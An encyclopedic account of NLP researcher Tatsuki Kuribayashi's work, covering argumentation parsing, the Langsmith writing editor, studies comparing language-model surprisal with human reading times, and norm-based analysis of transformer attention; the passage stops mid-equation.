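# Tatsuki Kuribayashi: career and research from Tohoku University to MBZUAI

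## Background and first work at Tohoku: arguments and writing tools (2017–2020)

Tatsuki Kuribayashi is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Since August 2025 he has been an assistant professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He compares language models with human readers and studies how the models work internally.

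A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In *言語モデルは言語学に何のエビデンスも与えないのでしょうか？* ("Do language models give linguistics no evidence at all?"), Kuribayashi (2025) explained the training to linguists as a quiz. A large body of text is cut into pieces, the last word of each piece is deleted, and a neural network is trained to fill it in. After *akemashite omedetō*, for instance, a trained network should give a high probability to *gozaimasu*, which completes the Japanese New Year greeting. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where a step called attention mixes a weighted sum of other words' vectors into each word's vector.

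Kuribayashi's work repeatedly uses two measures, surprisal and perplexity. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, $-\log_2 p$. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, a word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word that is certain has 0. The perplexity of a text is 2 raised to the average surprisal of its words. If half the words have 3 bits and half have 1 bit, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had to choose among four equally likely words each time. When models are compared on the same text, lower perplexity means better prediction. The writing-tool studies below instead hold the model fixed and compare texts, so high perplexity means that a text is unusual compared with the model's training data.

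### Inui's laboratory

Kuribayashi took all three of his degrees at Tohoku University in Japan under Kentaro Inui's supervision. According to his online CV, *Tatsuki Kuribayashi*, he received his bachelor's degree in March 2018, his master's in March 2020 and his PhD, on the cognitive plausibility of neural language models, in March 2022. He then stayed as a specially appointed research fellow until March 2023.

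Inui came to Tohoku in 2010 and led its NLP laboratory for over a decade, according to MBZUAI's *Kentaro Inui* (Inui has since moved to MBZUAI too). The group worked on a wide range of topics. Inui's papers from 2022 and 2023 alone cover the automatic scoring of students' short answers, the psychology of people who avoid fact-checking sites, and the internal workings of language models. Inui also has a continuing interest in education, particularly in analysing arguments and assessing writing, and Kuribayashi's first projects were closely related to this.

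### Finding the structure of an argument

Kuribayashi joined the laboratory in April 2017 as a fourth-year undergraduate. According to the slides of an award talk, *論述構造解析におけるスパン分散表現* ("Span representations in argumentation structure parsing"; Kuribayashi, Ouchi and colleagues, 2021), his choice of topic came from a beginners' study group, where he gathered that analysing context beyond a single sentence was considered hard.

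Kuribayashi worked on argumentation structure parsing. Kuribayashi, Ouchi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Span Representations in Argumentation Structure Parsing*, define it as predicting what role each unit of an argumentative text plays, such as claim or premise, and how the units relate, for example by support or attack. The talk's running example is a short essay on city life, which claims that cities offer more work than the countryside. One premise, that the jobs are also well paid, supports the claim. Another, "Of course living in a city is more expensive", attacks the claim, and a last one, "but incomes are higher too", counters that attack. The output is a tree with the claim at its root, which other programs can use for tasks such as grading essays. The study took the boundaries of the units as given and predicted only roles and links.

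In a preliminary analysis in 2017, Kuribayashi and colleagues had found that such trees tend to have certain shapes. Writers usually rebut an opposing view they bring up, seldom add support to it, and aim it at the main claim more often than at a premise. They also rarely build long chains of premises. But a typical parser predicted separately for each unit which other unit it attached to, and it represented each unit with a vector that mostly held information from inside that unit. Such a parser had little chance of using these regularities, which concern the whole text. One known remedy is to score combinations of links jointly, but doing this exactly is computationally intractable. Kuribayashi and colleagues instead put the wider context into the vectors.

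They did this first in a short paper at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, and then at greater length in the journal version.

First, a recurrent network runs over the entire text in both directions and produces a vector at every word. For a unit that stretches from word $i$ to word $j$, the unit's vector joins two differences:

$$[\,h_j - h_{i-1}\,;\; h_i - h_{j+1}\,]$$

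The left-hand part is the network's forward state after the unit's last word minus its state just before the first word, which leaves roughly what the unit added. The right-hand part is computed the same way from the backward pass. Because the states also reflect the words before the unit (or after it, in the backward pass), the unit's vector depends on its context. This method came from earlier work on other parsing tasks.

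The step specific to arguments was to split each unit into its argument marker ("I believe that", "Of course", "but", or nothing) and its content ("living in a city is more expensive"), using existing annotations or a word list. The sequence of markers alone shows the pattern of the argument, such as a claim followed by "of course" and then "but", almost regardless of topic. The contents show which propositions are about the same thing. So the model runs separate networks over the marker and content sequences, combines the results into a vector for each unit, runs another network over the units, and then chooses the links.

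The team tested the split by comparing models of equal size with and without it on two collections, the Persuasive Essay Corpus and the much smaller Arg-microtext corpus. They tried five types of pretrained word vectors as input, including GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word, and vectors from the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The figures below are macro-F scores out of 100 (an average over classes of a measure that combines precision and recall), first with the split and then without it.

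| Word vectors | Essays: links | Essays: link types | Microtexts: links | Microtexts: link types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 78.8 / 77.7 | 76.5 / 75.0 | 72.6 / 70.4 | 75.4 / 64.1 |
| ELMo | 80.7 / 80.3 | 79.0 / 78.2 | 73.9 / 73.2 | 77.2 / 71.3 |
| BERT | 80.9 / 80.4 | 78.0 / 74.9 | 73.0 / 69.9 | 71.1 / 64.2 |
| RoBERTa | 80.9 / 81.6 | 79.4 / 77.9 | 74.0 / 71.8 | 71.6 / 66.4 |
| XLNet | 82.2 / 80.6 | 78.5 / 77.8 | 75.8 / 73.6 | 73.7 / 69.3 |

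The split improves nearly every score in the table. It is less reliable for telling claims from premises, where three of the five essay scores fall slightly. The largest gains are on the microtexts, which makes sense if a small corpus has too few examples for a network to learn the large patterns unaided. Most gains on the essays are a point or two, so I would not conclude much from any single score there.

 

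The team also looked at the chains that had interested them from the start, in which a writer concedes an objection and then rebuts it. Accuracy on these chains in the essays rose from 67.8% to 71.6% with XLNet vectors and from 59.0% to 63.9% with GloVe, but fell slightly with BERT, from 69.3% to 68.8%. On a slide, Kuribayashi tentatively guessed that BERT had already learned some of this in training, part of which consists of judging whether one sentence follows another.

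In the talk, he acknowledged that the study, for better or worse, focused on surface patterns. Other researchers had meanwhile found that argument parsers rely too heavily on connecting words. A model may interpret "of course" and "but" correctly without being able to tell whether the rebuttal is good.

Two international conferences rejected the paper before ACL accepted it. The journal version, published in Japanese in December 2020, won the 2020 best paper award of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, which chose it from 28 papers.

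### From rough drafts to fluent sentences

Kuribayashi also worked on writing tools during this period, and co-founded a company before publishing papers on them. In May 2018, about a month into their master's course, he and his labmate Takumi Ito founded Langsmith. Tohoku University (2018) announced it that July as a wholly owned subsidiary of Machine Learning Solutions, a Tokyo firm with Inui as technical adviser. The company planned to build software that turns a user's simple sentences into natural prose, with academic papers as the first market.

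*Diamonds in the Rough* (Ito, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2019) set out the problem of sentence-level revision, which is to turn an early draft of a sentence into one fit for publication. The two founders, Ito and Kuribayashi, shared first authorship. Grammar checkers help when a sentence is nearly finished, but inexperienced authors working in a second language get stuck earlier, when the style is wrong or they can't find the right expression.

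Rough drafts are rarely published, so the team created some. They translated sentences from papers accepted at ACL 2018 into Japanese with Google Translate and discarded the bad translations. Japanese crowdworkers then had 15 minutes to translate three sentences back into English, and could leave a gap mark where they couldn't think of a good expression. After filtering, the team had 10,804 pairs of draft and published sentences, at a cost of about US$4,200. In one pair, the published sentence has "several key differences that make our work unique", and the worker wrote "some important difference to", a gap mark, and "our work unique".

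A third of the drafts contain such gaps. Turning a draft into its original takes 47 single-character edits on average, against about 12 in JFLEG, an existing collection for fluency correction. On a sample of 500 pairs, the drafts had a perplexity of 1,373 and the originals 147 under a simple language model built from computational-linguistics papers. However, the writers were translating rather than reporting work of their own, and most had never written a paper. Ito and colleagues defended this set-up by citing research that found second-language writers tend to compose in their first language and translate in their heads.

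They trained a transformer to restore good sentences that they had deliberately damaged. When they damaged the sentences only by deleting, swapping and masking words at random, the transformer's revisions of drafts overlapped less with the published sentences than the untouched drafts did, with a BLEU score of 8.2 against 9.8. The score rose to 15.4 when they added damage from three neural models, one that inserted grammar mistakes, one that removed academic style and one that dropped information. A leading grammar corrector of the time scored 11.9. Perplexity fell to 236 with the improved transformer, but only to 414 with the grammar corrector.

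Fluent output can still be wrong. Given a draft with a gap after "the above", the better model filled in "probabilities", but the published sentence has "equation". No system could determine from the sentence alone which word the author meant, which is a good reason to show the author several candidates, as the later editor does.

### TEASPN and the Langsmith editor

Connecting each of N text editors to each of M writing tools takes N × M separate integrations. Hagiwara, Ito and colleagues (2019), with Kuribayashi as third author, proposed *TEASPN* (pronounced "teaspoon"), a common protocol that requires each editor and each tool to support only one interface. They adapted it from the Language Server Protocol, which does the same job for programming languages, and changed fewer than 200 lines of code to make their client for the editor VS Code work.

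Twelve students and researchers each wrote one short text in an editor with all the tools built in and one in a plain editor, where they could use any outside tools they liked. Ten preferred the integrated version, and the texts written in it had a perplexity of 26.4, against 37.8 for the others. The perplexity result is somewhat suspect because the team measured it with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and the built-in completion feature drew on the same line of models. GPT-2 will naturally assign a low perplexity to text that a GPT-2 model generated.

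In *Langsmith*, Ito, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) then presented the company's editor for NLP papers. The user selects a sentence or part of one, and can type empty brackets where a phrase is missing. The system returns a varied list of rewrites, ranked from lowest to highest perplexity under a model tuned on NLP papers. So that the system would focus on the selected text, the team marked the stretches that changed most in some of the training sentences, and the editor puts the same marks around the user's selection. The editor also checks grammar and completes text using the paper's title and the current section.

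The evaluation used eight Japanese abstracts, machine-translated into English as first drafts. Sixteen Japanese students from an NLP laboratory each revised one draft with the full editor and another with only the grammar checker. Ito and colleagues scored how close the texts were to professional translations using BLEURT, an automatic measure on which higher is better. The unrevised drafts scored −0.70. The system running alone and students with only the grammar checker both scored −0.51, and students with the full editor scored −0.45. The difference was statistically significant but small, and no human judged the texts. The team said they planned a larger study with human evaluation. All sixteen students found the revision feature helpful, but only five said the same of text completion, and six did not find the empty brackets useful.

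Tohoku University announced the full version of Langsmith's editor in April 2021, a year after the trial version, in the press release *東北大発学生ベンチャーが論文執筆支援システムの正式版を世界向けにリリース* (2021). The full version added biology, chemistry and medicine to the original computing fields. Under an agreement described in the university's *大学の研究力強化と AI 技術の発展・利活用促進に向けた相互協力* (2022), its researchers and students could use the editor free from January 2022, and Langsmith received data on how they used it. Kuribayashi left the company in March 2023, just before he moved to Abu Dhabi.

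Another paper came out of it that October at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, again with Ito as first author and Kuribayashi as a co-author. *Use of an AI-Powered Rewriting Support Software in Context with Other Tools* examines a question the earlier tests had left aside, which is how writers can tell whether a suggested sentence is any good if their English is too weak to have written it. The team watched and interviewed non-native speakers as they polished their own academic essays with Langsmith. Most of them also used other tools, such as machine translation, and those who used machine translation understood and judged the suggestions differently from those who did not. Kim, Le and colleagues later studied the same difficulty independently in *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools*. Their participants used back-translation more than any other aid, but weighed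 it with other information when deciding whether to accept a suggestion.

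## Comparing language models with human readers (2020–2024)

In his work on writing tools, Kuribayashi used a language model's probabilities to judge texts. In 2020 he began using them to study language. He summed up the change as "Engineering → Language Science" on a slide from a later talk, *Signature of (Non-)Human-Like Sentence Processing in Large Language Models*.

### Word order in Japanese

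Japanese puts the verb last, but its word order is otherwise quite free. "A teacher gave a student a book" can start with the teacher or the book, because particles after the nouns show who gave what to whom. Linguists still assume that one order is canonical, and they have argued for decades about which one it is. They usually test their hypotheses by observing people, which is hard on a large scale, or by counting orders in a large corpus. Counting requires a program to find the relevant phrases, and the program's mistakes end up in the counts.

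In *Language Models as an Alternative Evaluator of Word Order Hypotheses*, Kuribayashi, Ito and colleagues (2020) proposed another way to identify canonical word order. The researcher writes the same sentence in several orders, computes the probability of each with a language model, and takes the most probable one as canonical. The team trained two kinds of transformer on 160 million Japanese sentences from the web, one processing text as single characters and the other as pieces of words.

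To check the method against human judgment, the team took other sentences from the web and made a second version of each by shuffling some of its phrases. Ten of the 756 crowdworkers judged each pair. The team kept about 2,600 pairs in which at least nine of the ten preferred the same order. The models' choices correlated with the workers' at 0.89 for the character-based model and 0.90 for the one based on word pieces. These correlations are strong, but they cover only pairs on which the workers largely agreed.

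They also compared the models with earlier linguistic studies. Ryohei Sasano and Manabu Okumura had counted how often the direct object comes before the indirect object with each of several hundred Japanese verbs. The models' preferences for 620 verbs correlated with these counts at 0.91 and 0.88. This check is less independent than the first, because language models also learn from how often word orders occur in text.

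The method is most useful where counting is difficult. The particle *wa*, which marks the topic of a sentence, often replaces the particle that shows a noun's role, so a program can't easily tell whether the topic is the subject or the object. But it is easy to take an ordinary sentence and make each noun phrase the topic in turn. Using these sentences, the team confirmed a claim by the linguist Hisashi Noda that phrases that come early in the canonical order are also more likely to become topics.

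Kuribayashi and his co-authors warned that researchers could mistake a model's quirks for facts about Japanese. They recommended using models only to narrow down hypotheses and then testing the remaining ones on people. They also said they wanted to compare machine and human language processing beyond word order.

### Surprisal and reading time

Kuribayashi worked mainly with Yohei Oseki of the University of Tokyo to compare language models with human readers. He lists Oseki on his slides as a close collaborator, and Oseki co-authored all three reading studies described below.

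The studies build on surprisal theory, which goes back to work by John Hale and Roger Levy in the 2000s. It is the hypothesis that the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. After "My hobby is reading a", most people expect "book" more than "music sheet", so they should take longer to read "music sheet". A word with 3 bits of surprisal should take three times as much extra time to read as a word with 1 bit.

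Why should the cost follow the logarithm of the probability? Kuribayashi (2024), in *From Cognitive Modeling to Typological Universals*, a talk at ETH Zurich, presented an argument by Nathaniel Smith and Levy. Suppose that people process a word in $k$ small pieces, and that each piece has a cost $c$ which depends on its probability given the pieces before it. Then

$$p(\text{word}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k, \qquad \text{cost}(\text{word}) = c(p_1) + c(p_2) + \cdots + c(p_k).$$

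If the pieces are very small, each $p_i$ is close to 1. If $c(1)=0$ and $c$ is roughly linear near 1, then $c(p_i)$ is about $a(1-p_i)$ for some constant $a$, which is about $-a\ln p_i$. The logarithms add up to $-a\ln p(\text{word})$, regardless of $c$'s shape at lower probabilities.

To compare models, researchers use a measure called psychometric predictive power. Reading times also depend on simpler things, above all a word's length and how common it is. So one first fits a statistical model that predicts reading times from these factors alone, and then a second one that also includes a language model's surprisal. The psychometric predictive power is the average gain:

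$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\log L_{\text{with surprisal}} - \log L_{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded reading times and $L$ is the likelihood of those times under the fitted model. A score of zero means surprisal does not improve the model's fit. Because readers of English often slow down just after a difficult word, the English analyses also include the surprisal of the two preceding words.

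### English and Japanese readers

Wilcox and colleagues (2020) tested over two dozen models in English and found that, in general, the better a model predicted the next word, the better its surprisal predicted reading times (*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*). Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) tested whether this also holds in Japanese (*Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*).

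They trained models in 39 settings for each language. Thirty-six came from combining three neural architectures, three amounts of training data and four stopping points in training. The other three used simple models based on counts of short word sequences. They trained each neural setting from three random starts, which made 111 models per language. The English reading times came from the Dundee Corpus, which records the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper texts. The Japanese times came from BCCWJ-EyeTrack, a similar but much smaller collection. Reading time was measured as gaze duration, the time a reader's eyes stay on a word before they first leave it.

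In English, models with lower perplexity tended to fit human reading better, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between perplexity and predictive power. In Japanese, this held only for the weaker models, those with a perplexity above 400, where the correlation was −0.68. Below 400 it was +0.53, so models that were better at predicting text tended to fit human reading worse. The Japanese model that fit human reading best was a recurrent network trained on a tenth of the data for only 1,000 updates, while others had 100,000.

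Kuribayashi and colleagues based their explanation on the uniform information density hypothesis, which holds that speakers try to spread information evenly over a sentence. Reading times in the two corpora suggest that information is spread less evenly in Japanese than in English. The standard deviation of gaze duration was 0.75 of the mean in Japanese and 0.44 in English, and Japanese readers sped up towards the end of a sentence while English readers kept a nearly steady pace. Training a language model pushes the probability of every next word towards 1, and if it succeeded completely, every word would have a surprisal of zero. The researchers suggested that such training suits English but gradually removes the unevenness needed to model Japanese readers.

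They tested this by treating surprisal as the gaze duration of an artificial reader. Japanese readers spend less time on verbs and modifiers than on other phrases. In the models that best predicted human reading, surprisal also depended strongly on the type of phrase. Below a perplexity of 400, this dependence weakened as perplexity fell.

The test fits the explanation, but the rank correlation behind the last point is only 0.34. Another human tendency, to find a phrase easier when more of its modifiers have come before it, became stronger in the better models, so training does not flatten every such tendency. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because no real model comes close to predicting every word with certainty, and some words are still far more surprising than others to good models.

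The Japanese data also consisted of only 218 sentences, and English and Japanese differ in many other ways, including their writing systems. Kuribayashi repeated in the 2024 talk that the exact cause was still unknown. One possible cause is that the Japanese corpus gives reading times for whole phrases, such as a noun with its particles, while the English corpus gives them for single words.

Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, then tested the rule in 13 languages. They trained 104 small transformers on text in these languages and compared them with eye-tracking data from readers of each. Models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better in 11 of the 13 languages, all except Finnish and German. This analysis combined surprisal with a measure of the reader's uncertainty before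 each word. With surprisal alone, the relationship held in ten languages and was reversed in German.

This makes it unlikely that English is a special case, at least for small models. But the eye-tracking data did not include Japanese, so the study did not test the original exception. Wilcox and colleagues suggested that the exception might be due to the Japanese writing system, which mixes syllabic signs with characters that stand for words or parts of words.

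### Shortening the context

Kuribayashi's 2022 PhD thesis was about how similarly neural language models and people process language. In his next study with Oseki, he looked at one obvious difference: a transformer can directly access every earlier word in its input, while human working memory is limited.

In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues shortened the models' context by deleting earlier words. They computed each word's surprisal from either the whole sentence so far or only the last 19, 9, 6, 4, 2 or 1 words. They tested 40 models, giving 280 combinations of model and context length. Four were OpenAI's English GPT-2 models, and the team trained the other 36 in English or Japanese.

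A model trained only on whole sentences might behave unexpectedly when its input starts mid-sentence. The team therefore trained half of their own models on text cut into chunks of random length and joined in random order, with a marker at each break. The table below shows psychometric predictive power, multiplied by 1,000, for the GPT-2 models and the models trained this way.

| Language and model | Whole sentence so far | Previous word only |
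|---|---|---|
| English: GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters) | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| English: GPT-2 large | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| English: GPT-2 medium | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| English: GPT-2 small (117 million) | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| English: own medium transformer | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| English: own small transformer | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| English: own recurrent network | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Japanese: own medium transformer | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Japanese: own small transformer | 10.7 | 12.8 |
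| Japanese: own recurrent network | 10.6 | 11.9 |

Limiting the context to the previous word helped most models and hurt none. In English, the larger models gained the most. GPT-2 small did much better than GPT-2 XL with the whole sentence, but the two did nearly equally well with one word of context. The models without the special training gained somewhat less from a short context, so the benefit does not come from models handling sentence fragments poorly.

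The effect also varied with a word's grammatical relation to earlier words. For each word, the team compared how well the long-context and short-context surprisals predicted its reading time, and then grouped the words by this relation. In English, the benefit of a long context was greatest for discourse elements and smallest for forms of "to be" that link a subject to a description. The variation between relations is only just statistically significant (p = 0.029 in English and 0.038 in Japanese), so the finding is tentative and needs further study.

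In English, a long context was not most helpful when a word was grammatically linked to something far back. In Japanese, it helped for links spanning two or three phrases but not for longer ones.

Kuribayashi and colleagues favoured the view that recent words dominate in human reading, though they did not conclude that people remember only one word. They also considered two other possibilities. Eye movements may reflect only the shallow part of reading, or the deletion may work just because it lowers a model's confidence in its prediction of the next word. In the second case, anything else that lowered that confidence could have the same effect.

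### Large models and rare words

A few months later, Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, offered a different account of why large models predict reading times poorly. They tested 17 English models from three families, with up to 66 billion parameters. In every family, the fit to reading times got worse with each step up in size.

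They then looked for the words that caused this. The larger the model, the more it underestimated the time people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, but people tend to read names more slowly than ordinary nouns, probably because names call up many associations. Large models also have lower surprisals overall, so the fitted statistical model gives more weight to each bit of surprisal. It then predicts too much time for words like "and" or "would", which have about the same surprisal in small and large models.

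Oh and colleagues (2024) supported this account in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*. They found that large models' disadvantage is greatest on the rarest words, which these models predict too accurately. All models learn rare words late in training, and larger ones learn them better.

This also helps reconcile the older and newer results. According to *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), most models' fit to human reading times improves until they have seen about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then declines. Small models with little training would still be improving, while GPT-2 and its successors are past that point.

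Another suspicion was that large models had seen the texts of the reading experiments during training. Wilcox and colleagues tested this by adding half or all of their experimental texts to the training data of small models, and found no significant difference.

The rare-word account may also explain why shortening the context improves the fit. In his 2024 talk, Kuribayashi quoted follow-up research, according to which a short context most likely helps because it weakens the associations a model uses to predict rare words. If so, the improvement is not good evidence about human memory. Deleting "Elvis" from the context would make "Presley" harder for the model to predict, even if a human reader still remembered "Elvis".

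However, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) cites recent work in which larger models predict reading data better. Kuribayashi also later found that the disadvantage of large models can reverse when the predictions come from their inner layers.

### Instruction tuning and prompts

By 2023 most people were using models that had gone through instruction tuning, further training that makes a language model follow users' requests. Developers often use human ratings of the model's answers in this training, so it might also make the model's expectations more human. Kuribayashi, by then in Abu Dhabi, examined this possibility with Oseki and Timothy Baldwin, his postdoc adviser.

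In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested 26 models on two English corpora, the Dundee Corpus and Natural Stories. For Natural Stories, people read stories one word at a time at their own pace. Seven of the models were instruction-tuned, and the rest were base models, trained only to predict text. Besides surprisal, the team tested two forms of entropy, which measure a model's uncertainty before it sees each word.

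In the direct comparison, the base models do not outperform the tuned ones. The table shows the psychometric predictive power of surprisal before and after tuning. These scores are not comparable with those in the previous table, because here the team averaged the reading times over readers.

| Model | Dundee | Natural Stories | Perplexity on Dundee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 | 76 → 153 |
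| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 | 75 → 123 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 | 78 → 112 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 | 98 → 132 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 | 78 → 93 |

Tuning raised the score in eight of these ten comparisons. In the other comparisons, it lowered scores mainly for the entropy measures of the LLaMA-2 models and for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which did worse than the larger of the two GPT-3 base models. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore reported that tuning had no consistent effect.

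The team reached its negative conclusion by taking perplexity into account. Among the base models, higher perplexity went with higher predictive power, as in the earlier studies of large models. Tuning raises perplexity, because a tuned model is no longer trained purely to predict text, so by that trend alone its predictive power should have risen too. The team plotted predictive power against perplexity, drew a line through the base models, and compared the tuned models with it. Of 34 results, 32 were below the line, meaning that a tuned model usually predicted reading times less well than expected of a base model with the same perplexity.

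This argument treats all increases in perplexity alike, but the 2022 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues found that models with nearly the same perplexity could differ a lot in predictive power, depending on what had raised their perplexity. The line therefore shows that tuning does not bring the benefit that a smaller model does, but it does not show that tuning does harm. The simplest evidence against tuned models is that none scored close to the smallest base models. On Dundee, the best tuned model scored 11.18 with surprisal, compared with 15.23 for GPT-2 small and 15.65 for the smallest OPT model.

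The team also tried to steer the tuned models with prompts. They put an instruction before each sentence, such as to complete it using the simplest or most complex grammar possible. In two of the instructions, they explained that people predict words less well than language models do. Requests for simple language generally worked better than requests for complex language, which would fit the theory that readers often make do with a rough, "good enough" analysis. Some prompts improved the entropy scores considerably, but 448 of 468 results were still below the line, and none beat the best small base models.

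Finally, they directly prompted the models to rank the words of a sentence by how much effort each takes to read. The rankings had almost no relation to reading times, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.12. Surprisal from the same models had correlations of 0.16 to 0.32. When prompted to rank words by probability instead, the models gave rankings that did not closely match the probabilities they computed.

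Kuribayashi and colleagues suggested two reasons why tuning doesn't help. The tuning texts may distort what a model has learned about ordinary language, or developers may be training the model to answer a wider range of questions than any one person could. They could not distinguish between these explanations because the companies had not released their tuning data. By the time they finished the paper, the GPT-3.5 models were no longer available, and OpenAI did not provide the word probabilities that such a study needs for its newer versions.

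## What transformers attend to: vector norms and later interpretability work (2020–2026)

The reading studies used only models' output probabilities. From 2020, Kuribayashi also studied how transformers compute these probabilities, mostly in projects that others led. Goro Kobayashi of Tohoku University led four studies of attention and the components around it, all co-authored with Kuribayashi, Sho Yokoi and Inui.

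### Weights and lengths

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. When a head updates a word, it gives every word in the text an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. Many researchers took the weights as a measure of how much each word contributes to the update. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed that the weight is only one of two factors in that contribution.

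Let $x_j$ be the vector of word $j$, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ its weight when the head updates word $i$. The head transforms each vector with a matrix $W^V$ and a constant vector $b^V$, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies it by another matrix, $W^O$:

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,(x_j W^V + b^V)\Big) W^O$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first, so $W^O$ can move inside the sum:

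$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Word $j$ therefore adds the vector $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ to the output, and the length, or norm, of that vector is the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$. A word with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, which is five times as long. Norm-based analysis measures these lengths instead of the weights alone.

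The two measures would agree if all transformed vectors were about equally long. But the lengths vary in BERT-base, a 12-layer model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length is on average 22% of the mean.

The difference matters most for the markers that BERT's input format adds at the start of a text and after each passage. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues found that heads often give the separator, the marker after each passage, a very large weight, but that BERT's predictions are hardly sensitive to that weight. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts and found that the markers, commas and full stops contribute little because their transformed vectors are short. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports a guess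 by Clark's team that heads put weight on the separator as a way of doing nothing, since a head's weights must add up to 1 and so can't all be zero.

BERT also reduces the influence of common words through vector length. Rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weight has almost no relation to frequency (0.06). Without markers and punctuation, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.28, a weaker but still clear contrast.

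The team then tested the method against human annotation. A translation model has to relate each word it writes to words in the source sentence, and linguists can mark the correct pairs by hand. Kobayashi and colleagues trained five German-to-English transformers from different random starts and, for each English word, picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest norm. When a model has just taken in "a" and is about to write "student", its early layers mostly pick out *ein* and its later layers *Schüler*, so the team tried matching the German word with both the English input word and the English output word. The table shows the alignment error rate in percent, where lower is better.

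| Method | Matched with output word | Matched with input word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Norms, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Norms, layer with the largest average norm | 83.0 | 25.0 |

Vector norms produced lower error rates than attention weights in every direct comparison. Their error rate of 25.0% was also lower than the 28.4% of fast_align, a standard word-alignment program, though an older program, GIZA++, did better at 21.0%. Finding the best layer usually requires the correct alignments. With the input word, choosing the layer with the largest average norm picks the best layer without them, but with the output word this rule fails badly, and the team could not explain why.

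An earlier Japanese version of the study won one of the two best paper awards given among 396 papers at the 2020 annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, according to Kuribayashi's publication list.

### The rest of the layer

After attention, a residual connection adds the word's original vector back to the output, and layer normalization rescales the result. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the method to all three steps. Normalization divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector's entries, but once that number is known, the remaining operations apply to each term separately, so the vector can still be split exactly.

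The team grouped the terms into those that come from other words and those that come from the word itself, and defined a context-mixing ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{sum of terms from other words}\rVert}{\lVert \text{sum of terms from other words}\rVert + \lVert \text{sum of terms from word } i\rVert}$$

The average ratio, in percent, depends heavily on how much of the layer one counts.

| What the analysis includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
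|---|---|---|
| Attention, by weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, by norms | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention and residual connection, assumed to count equally | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Attention and residual connection, by norms | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| All three steps, by norms | 18.8 | 16.2 |

With all three steps included, only 19% of a word's new vector comes from other words, whereas judging by the weights alone, almost all of it does. The main reason is that the output of attention is much shorter than the vector that the residual connection adds back. This helps explain why other researchers could replace the learned weights of many heads with uniform ones and lose almost no performance. Still, 19% in each of twelve layers can add up to a lot of context by the last layer.

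Masked words are an exception, which makes sense because BERT can only predict a hidden word from its context. Their ratio is 19–30% in the middle and later layers, against 15–20% overall. Most of the findings held across 32 models, but the effect of word frequency did not. In BERT-base, common words tend to take in a larger share of context than rare words, and this pattern is stronger in BERT-large. The smaller BERT models show either no such pattern or the reverse.

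The next study went to the other end of the model. The prediction head is the last step, which turns a word's final vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. (The logit lens, which Kuribayashi later used in his reading research, applies this step to middle layers.) Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, examined its bias terms, which are constant vectors that training sets once and for all. In GPT-2 there is one such vector, $b$, and with $E$ as the matrix of output word vectors, the scores before conversion to probabilities are

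$$(z + b)\,E^\top = zE^\top + bE^\top,$$

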